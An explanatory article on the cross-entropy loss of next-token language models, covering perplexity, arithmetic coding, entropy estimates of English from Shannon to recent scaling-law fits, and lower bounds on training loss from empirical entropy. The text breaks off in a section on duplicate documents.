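# What zero training loss would mean for large language models trained on next-token prediction

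## Next-token prediction and how its loss is computed

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers first train the model by having it predict each next piece in an enormous body of text and adjusting the network to give the piece that actually follows a higher probability. The loss is a single number that measures how far the predictions fall short. A loss of zero on the training texts would mean that the model gave every piece, in its place, a probability of 1. Some people interpret zero loss as perfect understanding and others as mere copying. Whether either conclusion follows depends on what the loss measures and which text it is computed on.

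### From text to probabilities

A token is a piece of text, which can be a word, part of a word or a symbol such as a comma. A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which commonly has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The tokens before the predicted one are its context.

For each context the network computes one real number per vocabulary entry. These scores are the logits. They can be negative and they need not add up to anything in particular, so a further step, the softmax function, converts them into probabilities: raise *e* to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the sum of all of them. If $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

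$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in their textbook chapter *Large Language Models* with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Since *e* raised to any finite power is positive, softmax never yields exactly 0 or 1. A model can therefore approach zero loss, by pushing the correct token's logit further above the rest, but never reach it. It can get very close, since a logit lead of 20 over each of 100,000 other tokens gives the correct token a probability of about 0.9998.

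### The loss on one sentence

At each position the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Jurafsky and Martin obtain this from a more general quantity, the cross-entropy between a correct distribution and a predicted one, which sums over the whole vocabulary. In language modelling the "correct" distribution comes straight from the text: 1 for the token that actually follows and 0 for all others. Every term but one drops out, and averaging over a text of $T$ tokens gives the cross-entropy loss,

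$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is its context. Even where several continuations would have been reasonable, the target puts all its weight on the one in the text. A model learns to spread its probabilities only because similar contexts elsewhere in the data continue differently.

In this example, the tokeniser makes each word of "The kettle began to whistle" one token. The probabilities below are invented, and are powers of one half to keep the arithmetic simple.

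| Context | Next token | Probability | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start of text) | The | 1/8 | 2.08 | 3 |
| The | kettle | 1/512 | 6.24 | 9 |
| The kettle | began | 1/16 | 2.77 | 4 |
| The kettle began | to | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| The kettle began to | whistle | 1/8 | 2.08 | 3 |
| | **Total** | 1/1,048,576 | 13.86 | 20 |

Natural logarithms give the loss in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. The total probability is the product of the five token probabilities, so the losses, being logarithms, add. The average loss is 2.77 nats, or 4 bits, per token. Raising *e* to the loss in nats gives the perplexity, which is 16 here. This means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. A loss of zero corresponds to a perplexity of 1. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still)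 not plateauing* that "log-perplexity", a term common in current writing, means the same thing as cross-entropy loss.

One unlikely word, "kettle", accounts for 9 of the 20 bits. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A probability of 0.01 for the actual token gives a loss of 4.6 nats, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Per-token figures also depend on the tokeniser. Suppose a different tokeniser split "kettle" and "whistle" into two tokens each, and the model's total for the sentence stayed at 20 bits. The average over seven tokens would fall to 2.86 bits and the perplexity to about 7.2, though the model would be predicting no better. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a method for comparing language models, avoids this problem by dividing the total by the size of the text in bytes. The kettle sentence takes up 27 bytes, so its loss is 0.74 bits per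 byte under either tokeniser.

### Loss as the length of a code

Those 20 bits are also bits in the computer storage sense. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the link, which relies on arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s.

The sender and receiver each have a copy of the same model. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the tokens in the vocabulary, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. "The" gets a slice of width 1/8. The sender keeps that slice and divides it using the model's probabilities for the second position, where "kettle" gets 1/512 of it. After five tokens, the remaining interval has a width of 1/1,048,576, or 2 to the power −20. The sender then transmits a binary fraction inside it, and identifying an interval that narrow takes about 20 binary digits.

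The receiver repeats the divisions. The transmitted number lies in the slice for "The", so the first token is "The". The receiver adds it to the context, gets the model's probabilities for the second position, and continues until the text is complete. *Lossless Compression* (2025), a paper on evaluating forecasting models in this way, puts the overhead at typically less than 2 bits for an entire sequence, however long.

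Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, ran the procedure with Qwen3 models on a megabyte of English news from 2026. The articles were published after the models' release, so they were unlikely to be in the training data. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, compressed the text to 0.80 bits per byte, and one with 14 billion compressed it to 0.60, compared with about 3.0 for the standard compression program gzip. A compressor can also serve as a predictor. Delétang and colleagues used gzip to generate text, though poorly, by treating shorter codes as higher probabilities.

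These figures don't include the size of the model, which the receiver also needs. The smallest Qwen3 model takes about 600 megabytes of parameters to decompress one megabyte of news. Greene counts the parameters in a second set of results, because otherwise a program that contained the whole dataset would appear to compress it perfectly. Likewise, as the loss on a text approaches zero, the message shrinks to almost nothing, so the model must already contain the information needed to rebuild the text.

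### Training and use

During training, the model's context always contains the real preceding text, not its own guesses. In the example, the model gave "kettle" a probability of only 1/512, but its input for the third position is still "The kettle". This technique is called teacher forcing.

When a model generates text, there is no real text to supply the next token, so a program picks one from the model's probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The program can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling, or always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Temperature sampling lies between the two. The program divides the logits by a number, the temperature, before the softmax. In the "So long and thanks for" example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. The generated text therefore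 depends on the picking rule as well as the model.

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that many disputes about language models confuse training, where the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, with generation, where it predicts from its own output. One side cites the mathematical fact that if a model gave exactly the true probability of each next token in every context, text sampled from it would have exactly the same distribution as text from the source. The other side worries that errors accumulate, since with a 1% chance of a wrong token at each step, the chance of at least one wrong token in 200 is above 86%.

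Bachmann and Nagarajan think the second argument settles little, because a program around the model could check its output and backtrack. They are more concerned that teacher forcing may fail to produce an accurate predictor in the first place, and they construct a simple path-finding task on which it fails.

*Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) suggests that a model trained only on real text may behave inconsistently once its context contains its own output, especially tokens it did not see in training. Even a training loss of zero would not rule this out, because the training loss constrains the model only in contexts that occur in the training texts, and one odd choice early in a reply can take the model outside those contexts.

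### Which text, and which model

The same formula gives different quantities depending on the text it averages over. The training loss is the average over the text the model trained on. The expected loss is the average over fresh text from the same source, and it cannot fall below the source entropy, the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the source's true probabilities. Measuring the expected loss directly would take an unlimited supply of fresh text, so researchers estimate it with the held-out loss, which they compute on text kept out of training.

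*N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), describes two easy ways to spoil the separation between training and held-out text. If test sentences slip into the training data, the model gives them artificially high probabilities. If developers repeatedly test on the same held-out text while adjusting a model, they may end up tuning it to that text without training on it.

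In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's held-out losses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed the measure as a common standard for AI developers. The data cover 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all scored on one fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. These numbers estimate the expected loss on OpenAI's code and similar text, but they are a poor guide to the loss on very different text, such as personal letters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI acknowledges the held-out set was small, and that a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have affected the comparison.

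All 13 figures are for base models, which have had only next-token training. The assistants that people talk to have also had post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into two stages. In instruction tuning, developers keep the cross-entropy loss but train the model on instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, they use reinforcement learning or a similar method to make the model favour the responses that people preferred. Raschka writes that, roughly, pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Post-training changes the model's probabilities, so a base model's loss does not apply to the assistant built from it.

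### Three meanings of perfect prediction

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin every day and posts a web page with the date, the words "Today the coin came up" and the result. A model's training data includes the page for 3 March, which reports heads. What would it take to predict such pages perfectly?

Zero training loss could mean reproducing the training texts. On the page that records the coin toss for 3 March, the model would give "heads" a probability of 1, and its loss on that token would be zero. General knowledge about coins can't predict that result, so the model must have stored it with the date. This is memorisation, which means keeping specifics of the training texts that general regularities would not predict. Without the dates, even memorisation would not bring the loss to zero. If two training pages were identical up to the result and one continued with "heads" and the other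 with "tails", no model could give both a probability of 1. The training loss could then go no lower than the empirical entropy, which is the uncertainty left by the next-token frequencies in the training set.

Perfect prediction could also mean giving the true probability of each continuation. For a fair coin, that is 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, whatever the date. The model's loss on the result is then 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, on every page, whether or not the page was in the training data. A model can partly combine this ideal with the previous one by storing the result for 3 March and giving even odds for dates it has not seen. If it were also nearly certain on new pages, giving "heads" a probability of 0.99, its average loss there would be 2.31 nats, more than three times the loss from giving even odds.

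In the most demanding sense, predicting the next token means foreseeing the continuation that was actually written. The model would have to give a probability of 1 to the side the coin will show on each new page. Only this would bring the loss on new pages to zero. Storing every past page would not help, since the tosses are independent, and neither would knowing that the coin is fair. The model would need information about the toss itself, which the text before the result does not contain.

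## The lower bound on loss for new text

No model can average less than 1 bit of loss per toss when predicting new tosses of a fair coin. Most text mixes words that are nearly as unpredictable as a coin toss with words that the context almost determines. The lowest expected loss a model can reach on such text is the entropy of the source that produces it. This is easy to prove, but estimating the entropy of English is much harder. Estimates since 1951 range from about 1.3 bits per character to about 0.5, and under one conjecture the limit is zero.

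### Why no model can beat the source entropy

Take a single context. Let $p_i$ be the true probability that token $i$ comes next, and $q_i$ the probability that the model gives it. Token $i$ turns up with probability $p_i$ and then costs $-\log q_i$, so the expected loss is the sum on the left below. Adding and subtracting $\sum p_i \log p_i$ splits it in two:

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i + \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

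The sum $-\sum p_i \log p_i$ is the entropy of the source in this context. It contains no $q$, so changing the model cannot change it. The remaining sum is the KL divergence, the extra loss that arises because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones.

The KL divergence is never negative. For any positive $x$, $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Setting $x = q_i/p_i$ for every token that can occur gives

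$$-\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} \le \sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i} - 1\right) = \sum_i q_i - \sum_i p_i \le 0$$

The last step holds because the $p_i$ add up to 1 and the $q_i$ to at most 1. The KL divergence is zero only if the model gives every token its true probability.

Suppose that in some collection of stories, "She ordered a cup of" continues with "tea" three times in four and with "coffee" otherwise. The table shows the loss, in bits, that different models would have on the next word.

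| Model's probability for "tea" | Loss if "tea" follows | Loss if "coffee" follows | Average loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 2.00 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 1.67 | 0.86 |

Compared with the true probabilities, the model that gives "tea" 0.99 has a loss 0.40 bits lower when tea comes up and 4.64 bits higher when coffee does. Tea comes up three times as often as coffee, which isn't often enough to make up the difference, so the model does worse on average. Its loss on a small sample can still fall below the source entropy if tea comes up unusually often, because the bound applies to the average over unlimited new text.

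For whole texts, both parts become averages over contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs. The bound is zero only if the source is deterministic, meaning that every context that can occur leaves just one possible next token. A program that prints the square numbers in order is such a source. (Whether a predictor with limited computing power could work out the next token is a separate matter.)

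### What the "true distribution" of text could mean

The derivation assumes that each context has true probabilities for the next token. Tossing a coin many times and counting the results gives an estimate of its probabilities. But a context of a few dozen words or more has usually occurred only once, with one continuation, so counting doesn't give a useful estimate.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon treated English as the output of a random process with fixed statistics, and most later work on the entropy of text does the same. This process is hypothetical, and *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) concludes that it seems impossible to name the correct probability distribution for texts. It suggests instead measuring individual texts by their algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the text, which requires no probabilities.

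In practice, people who train models fix a procedure for collecting text, such as drawing pages at random from a web crawl, and take the distribution to be whatever that procedure produces. This gives the expected loss a definite meaning, but the bound then depends on how the text is collected, so there is no single bound for "language". *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) points out that researchers first have to decide whether they mean one register of one language or any register of any language.

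The bound also depends on the amount of context. On average, knowing more of the preceding text never increases uncertainty about the next character. Shannon calculated that a letter of English carries 4.70 bits if all 26 letters are equally likely, and 4.14 bits given how common each letter is. Knowing the previous letter reduces this to 3.56 bits, and knowing the previous two reduces it to about 3.3. Shannon defined the entropy of English as the limit of this series as the context grows indefinitely. A model with a fixed context window has a somewhat higher bound because it can't use text from before the window.

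The choice of tokeniser affects the bound per token, as it does any per-token loss, but not the bound per character.

Nobody can observe the true probabilities after a long context, so nobody can calculate the KL divergence and subtract it from a model's loss to find the entropy. A model's loss on enough new text does give an upper bound, since the source entropy can't be higher than a predictor's expected loss. A lower bound requires further assumptions.

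### Estimates from human guessing and betting

Shannon used people as predictors. A subject read the beginning of an unfamiliar passage and guessed the next character, either one of 26 letters or a space, until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In one run of 102 characters, the subject got 79 right on the first guess.

The list of guess numbers contains the same information as the passage, because an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the passage from it. So if $q_i$ is the fraction of characters that took $i$ guesses, the entropy of the text is at most $-\sum q_i \log_2 q_i$. Shannon also proved a lower bound, $\sum i\,(q_i - q_{i+1}) \log_2 i$, for an ideal guesser who tries the characters in order of their true probability.

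The main experiment used 100 samples of 15 letters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, plus a test in which the subject knew the preceding 100 letters. The lower and upper bounds were 3.2 and 4.0 bits per letter with no context, 1.2 and 2.1 with 14 letters known, and 0.6 and 1.3 with 100 letters known. Shannon summed this up as roughly one bit per letter for "ordinary literary English".

Shannon's samples were small, and human guessers aren't ideal, but his rough calculations suggested that the lower bound was low enough to hold anyway. People generally guessed somewhat worse on newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney tried to narrow the range by having computer models of known entropy play the same game. The true entropy lay 86% of the way from the lower bound to the upper one with one character of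 context, and 66% of the way with five. Mahoney calculates that if English lies less than 60% of the way up Shannon's range, its entropy is below about 1.0 bit per character.

A guess shows which letter the person ranks first but not how sure the person is. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had people bet instead. Suppose a bettor spreads all their money over the 27 characters in proportion to their probabilities, and receives 27 times the stake on the character that appears. After $n$ characters, a starting capital of 1 has grown to $S_n = 27^n \times q(\text{text})$, where $q(\text{text})$ is the probability the bettor gave to the whole text. Rearranging gives the bettor's loss:

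$$\text{bits per character} = \log_2 27 - \frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n$$

Cover and King estimated about 1.3 bits per character, meaning that a bettor's money grew about elevenfold with each character. This is again an upper bound, since a better-informed bettor would have won more, giving a lower estimate.

### The Chinchilla constant

The best-known modern figure was a by-product. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to know how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, they trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

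$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The term with $N$ is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with $D$ is the loss added by limited training data. Both shrink towards zero as the model and the data grow, leaving $E$. The fitted value of $E$ was 1.69 nats per token, and Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". This interpretation is still common and appears, for example, in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

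Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. The original data were not public, so they recovered 240 data points from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Their fit gave an $E$ of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original team confirmed that the difference arose mainly because their own fitting program had stopped too early. They had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the values small enough to meet the program's stopping condition too soon.

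These figures can be compared with Shannon's by converting them to bits and dividing by the number of characters per token. At 4.5 characters per token, 1.69 nats becomes 2.44 bits per token, or 0.54 bits per character, and the refitted value becomes 0.58. Both are just below Shannon's lower bound of 0.6, but they don't refute it. The models used far more context than 100 letters, and their training mix was 45% web pages, 30% books and 4% computer code, with the rest from news, Wikipedia and another web collection. The conversion is also approximate. At 4 characters per token, the original constant would be 0.61, just above Shannon's bound.

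### Why a fitted constant need not be the source entropy

$E$ is the loss of an infinitely large model trained on infinite text, and the losses of real models constrain it only loosely. A fit with a higher $E$ and smaller terms for finite model size and data can give almost the same losses over the range that anyone has trained. For the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the original fit, with unrounded values, predicts a loss of 1.92, of which 0.23 would disappear with unlimited scale. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues predicts 1.97, of which only 0.16 would disappear. The two fits differ by 0.05 in the loss they predict for this model and by 0.12 in $E$.

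Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found this problem in four published sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data. They fitted the formula to each set in the usual way, then searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, fits that were equally good on the data differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted was needed to reach a given loss. Some of that spread came from imperfect fitting, since the standard procedure missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. But on artificial data, two fits that were both within 1% of the best still differed by a factor of about 75.

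The formula may also have the wrong form. It assumes that adding parameters lowers the loss by the same amount however much text there is. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that model size and data interact, and that increasing both together lowers the loss more than the formula predicts. Their version is $L = E + R^k$, where $R$ is the sum of the two shrinking terms and $k$ is an extra constant to fit. Setting $k = 1$ gives the original formula.

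On the largest runs in their own experiments, which they had kept out of the fit, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. At the far end of another group's data, it fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. An older formula by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) has no constant term, so it implies a loss of zero in the limit. Whether the extrapolated loss levels off above zero can therefore depend on the formula chosen beforehand.

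*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts losses less accurately the further it extrapolates. Estimating $E$ requires the furthest extrapolation, because $E$ is the loss the formula predicts in the limit of infinite model size and data.

Even a perfect fit would describe only one way of building models. Bryant and Liu (2026) note in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the fitted constants absorb the architecture, the training data and the training recipe. If transformers of a certain kind can't exploit some regularity at any size, perhaps because it spans more text than their context window holds, the resulting extra loss is included in $E$. That would put $E$ above the source entropy, but errors in the fit can push it either way, so $E$ is not a reliable upper or lower bound on that entropy.

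### Newer measurements

A model's measured loss on new text is an upper bound on the lowest achievable loss. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats per token for Llama-3.3-70B on 925 Reddit stories, or 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character at 3 to 4 characters per token. The loss was lower on children's stories and higher on modern poetry.

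They also tried to explain the figure. A language model split each story into at most four coherent chunks, then split those again, down to single words or short phrases. The chunk sizes resembled those from purely random splitting, which has an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token. The match between the two numbers is suggestive, but it doesn't give the missing lower bound, because real stories may follow a more regular plan than random splitting does.

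The figures for other texts are much lower. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites 0.54 bits per byte for Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) and 0.55 for DeepSeek V3, both on excerpts from the Pile, a large mixed collection. A byte of English is about one character, so models have reached the same number on the Pile that the Chinchilla fit gives as the limit for a different collection. The two results are consistent because each collection has its own bound.

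Badger and Neligeorge want to estimate entropy more directly because they consider approaching it with ordinary next-token predictors computationally infeasible. They observe that an ordinary model has to predict each token while also judging which tokens are predictable at all, and that both tasks are hard. Their design adds a second network, an encoder, which reads the whole passage, including the tokens still to come, and condenses it into a short list of numbers. The predictor receives this list along with the preceding tokens.

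Taken alone, the predictor's loss would then mean little, because the list can give away the answers. Badger and Neligeorge therefore charge for it. They divide the size of the list in bits by the number of tokens in the passage and add the result to the loss:

$$\text{entropy estimate} = \frac{\text{bits in the list}}{\text{tokens in the passage}} \times \ln 2 + \text{loss in nats per token}$$

One of their early designs got the prediction loss down to 0.3 nats per token, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary model that used the same compute. But its list held 1,024 numbers of 4 bits each for a passage of 512 tokens, which adds 8 bits, or 5.54 nats, per token, for a total of 5.84. Later versions use a much shorter list, typically 64 numbers for 1,024 tokens. At 8 bits per number, the list adds only 0.35 nats per token, and these versions train more efficiently than ordinary models.

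The total is still an upper bound because the list and the corrected predictions together form a code from which a receiver could rebuild the text. The experiments were small, with models of 75 to 250 million parameters. If the efficiency advantage holds at larger scale, the method could lower the upper bound with less computing power.

### Does the curve level off?

Shannon thought that the uncertainty per character had nearly levelled off by about 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the measurement using language models and contexts of up to about 10,000 characters. They used OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B and a 1.7-billion-parameter model of their own, trained on at most a hundredth as much data as the others. At each position in a text, they recorded the code length, which is the loss on the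 next token in bits. They converted tokens to characters to compare models with different tokenisers.

Their main test used C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages, and averaged results over 30,000 long passages for each model. At 100 characters of context, the code lengths were within Shannon's bounds. They kept falling slowly up to the longest contexts, with no sign of a plateau in any of the four models. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the models gave nearly identical results. The model they had trained themselves did somewhat worse, and they could test it only up to 2,048 tokens.

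Code lengths for Wikipedia text also kept falling, but those for poems from Project Gutenberg were much greater and seemed to reach a real plateau. The poetry test stopped at 2,048 tokens, or about 8,000 characters.

As the context grew, a larger share of tokens had an uncertainty near zero, which accounted for about half of the decline in the average. The rest came from a slow decline in uncertainty among the other tokens.

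The models may be recalling memorised pages rather than exploiting the structure of English. Three of them came from large laboratories and had trained on trillions of tokens, which may have included some of these pages, and a long context would help a model recognise a page it had memorised. Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether the differences between genres come from the texts or from the training data. But they also found long-range structure without using any model, by counting how often pairs of characters occur at a given distance. In C4, the information that one character carries about another shrinks by only about a quarter for each tenfold increase in distance, and it remains detectable over thousands of characters. Distant parts of a web page are therefore related, but this result doesn't show how much a perfect predictor could gain from the relation.

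They also tracked their own model during training and found that it learned to use short contexts quickly and long ones much more slowly. Longer training would therefore probably lower the curve most at the longest contexts, where it is already falling.

The curve can be extended beyond 10,000 characters in different ways. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) applies a theory of random grammars to the same measurements and attributes the slow decline to a reader gradually working out the text's effective grammar. It assumes that, at long contexts, the remaining uncertainty of a reader who already knew that grammar would hardly change. On this account, the curve should eventually level off above zero.

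### Hilberg's conjecture

The alternative is that it never levels off. In 1990 Hilberg reanalysed Shannon's data in a paper whose German title asks whether the well-known limit was a misinterpretation of the experiments. Let $H(n)$ be the total entropy of a block of $n$ characters. If each character adds at least some fixed amount of new information, $H(n)$ grows in proportion to $n$. Hilberg proposed that it grows roughly as the square root:

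$$H(n) \approx C\sqrt{n}, \qquad \text{so the next character adds about } \frac{C}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

Every fourfold increase in context would then halve the uncertainty about the next character, so someone who knew an infinite stretch of preceding text could predict the next character with certainty. This is mathematically possible even for a random source, and *Regular Hilberg Processes* (2015) and *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) both construct examples. Badger and Neligeorge, however, take a writer's freedom to choose words as evidence that language has non-zero entropy. One idea behind the conjecture is that texts repeatedly refer to a large stock of facts. A fact is informative the first time a reader meets it and predictable afterwards, so a reader who has seen enough text would meet fewer and fewer surprises.

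The evidence for Hilberg's version is thin. Shannon's data went up to only about 100 characters. Another argument relied on how the longest repeated passage in a text grows with the length of the text, but, as *Multiperiodic Processes* explains, later proofs showed that this growth implies a zero rate for a different measure, the Rényi entropy. Most researchers suppose that the entropy rate is positive. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) calls the original conjecture too strong and describes the relaxed version now in use. It keeps a power of $n$ but adds a term that grows in proportion to $n$:

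$$H(n) \approx hn + Cn^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

The uncertainty about the next character still falls for ever, but towards $h$, which is above zero.

The measurements by Scheibner and colleagues don't settle whether the limit is zero. They write that the continuing decline is consistent with a limit of zero, though it is much slower than the data at short contexts would suggest. Under Hilberg's square-root law, an uncertainty of 1 bit at 100 characters would drop to 0.1 bits at 10,000. A slower measured decline doesn't rule this out, because code lengths are upper bounds and a better predictor might show the steeper decline. A decline over any finite range couldn't prove that the limit is zero either, since the relaxed version also predicts a decline.

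If Hilberg was right, the loss on English would have no positive lower bound for a predictor with unlimited context. It would still have one for every model with a fixed context window and for every text of finite length. With 1 bit of uncertainty at 100 characters, $C$ is 20, and a novel of a million characters would contain 20,000 bits of entropy. A model predicting the novel from its first character would therefore have an expected total loss of at least 20,000 bits, or 0.02 bits per character on average.

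## How low the loss on the training data can go

Counting which tokens follow each context in a training set gives an exact lower bound on the training loss. This is possible because the training set is finite and fixed, whereas nobody can observe the true probabilities behind English text. For a large collection of distinct documents, the bound is close to zero, far below the loss that any model reaches on new text. It is exactly zero only in special cases, and a network with finite weights can approach the bound but not reach it.

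### Empirical entropy

Let $\hat\pi_j$ be the share of all positions in the training set at which context $j$ occurs, and $\hat p_{j,z}$ the share of those positions at which token $z$ comes next. The empirical entropy is

$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_j \hat\pi_j \sum_z \hat p_{j,z} \log \hat p_{j,z}$$

The argument for new text also applies to the training data, with the counted frequencies in place of the true probabilities. The training loss equals the empirical entropy plus the KL divergence between the counted frequencies and the model's probabilities, so the loss can't be lower than the empirical entropy.

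If a context in the training data is always followed by the same token, it adds nothing to the minimum loss, because the model can give that token a probability of 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. A context followed by different tokens in different places adds a positive amount, so the training loss can approach zero only if every context in the training set has a single continuation.

Data compression researchers use the same quantity to judge compression programs. *Compressed Text Indexes* (2007) explains that the quantity applies to any finite text, with no assumption about the text's source.

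### A corpus of two documents

Take a training set that consists of "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", with each word as one token.

| Context | Continuations in the training set | Lowest possible average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| (start of text) | the, the | 0 |
| the | cat, cat | 0 |
| the cat | sat, ran | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

A model minimizes its loss after "the cat" by giving each verb a probability of 1/2. The loss is then ln 2 nats per document, or 0.23 nats per token.

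Even a model that had memorized both documents perfectly would have to divide its probability between them, because the words "the cat" don't indicate which document they come from.

The total loss does not depend on where the documents diverge. With "cats sleep" and "dogs sleep", only the first word is uncertain, and the loss is again ln 2 per document.

### Ten billion documents

The same reasoning works for any number of documents if the model predicts each token from all the preceding text in the document. By the chain rule of probability, the losses on the tokens of a document $d$ add up to $-\ln q(d)$, where $q(d)$ is the probability the model gives to the whole document.

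Now take $D$ distinct documents. Their probabilities can add up to at most 1. (An end-of-text token closes each document, so a short document still counts as different from a longer one that begins with the same words.) The average of $-\ln q(d)$ is lowest when every document gets an equal share, $1/D$. Dividing by the mean length $\bar T$ gives the bound per token:

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} -\ln q(d) \;\ge\; \ln D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L_{\text{train}} \;\ge\; \frac{\ln D}{\bar T}$$

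Suppose a training set contains 10 billion distinct documents averaging 1,500 tokens each. That is 15 trillion tokens, about eleven times as many as Chinchilla trained on. The natural logarithm of 10 billion is 23.0, so the lower bound on the training loss is 23.0/1,500, or about 0.015 nats per token, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.015.

The lowest possible loss is about 33.2 bits per document, just under the 34 binary digits needed to give each of 10 billion documents its own number. A model that had memorised every document perfectly would incur all of this loss on the opening words, while they narrowed the possibilities down to one document, and would then predict the rest with certainty.

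*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) contains a simpler version of this result. If a model memorises $N$ distinct names and then has to produce one without a prompt, its lowest possible loss is $\log N$. The paper also includes the case of a numbered list of values, where the model receives a number and has to recall its value. The loss can then approach zero because each number has only one value.

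If every web page in the training data began with a unique address, and the developers left the address out of the loss, the lowest possible training loss on the rest of the page would be zero. The same would be true in instruction tuning if the loss covered only the responses and no prompt appeared with two different responses.

### Why real training losses are much higher

Ordinary training leaves models with losses far above 0.015 nats, the bound for the example corpus. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026), which tests approximations of some functions inside language models that need less computation, reports training losses of 2.54 and 2.63 for two unmodified models after 100 billion tokens, roughly 170 times the bound.

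Recorded training losses stay above the empirical entropy partly because of how developers measure them. They usually compute the loss on each batch of text just before the model learns from that batch. If the model sees each text only once, the recorded figure is in effect a loss on new text, so on average it can't fall below the source entropy. To get close to the empirical entropy, a model would have to go over the same texts many times and have enough parameters to store them.

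OpenAI's published held-out losses are lower, partly because they were measured on computer code. Pachocki gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a more recent model. Even the last figure is about 50 times 0.015, but the $\ln D$ bound does not apply to these losses because the models did not train on that text.

A low bound on the training loss doesn't mean that the text is predictable, because the bound depends only on the number of distinct documents and their mean length. Ten billion documents of random tokens with that mean length would also have a bound of 0.015 nats, although the source entropy of tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 is 11.5 nats.

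According to *On Empirical Entropy* (2011), empirical entropy stops being a reasonable measure of complexity for almost all texts roughly when the number of possible contexts exceeds the length of the text. A vocabulary of 100,000 already gives $10^{15}$ possible three-token contexts, about 67 times the length of the 15-trillion-token corpus.

### Duplicates

Exact copies lower the bound, because a model can give a document that occurs often a larger share of its probability. If document $d$ occurs $n_d$ times among $D$ documents in total, its best share is $n_d/D$, and the average cost per document becomes

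$$\sum_d \frac{n_d}{D}\,\ln\frac{D}{n_d}$$

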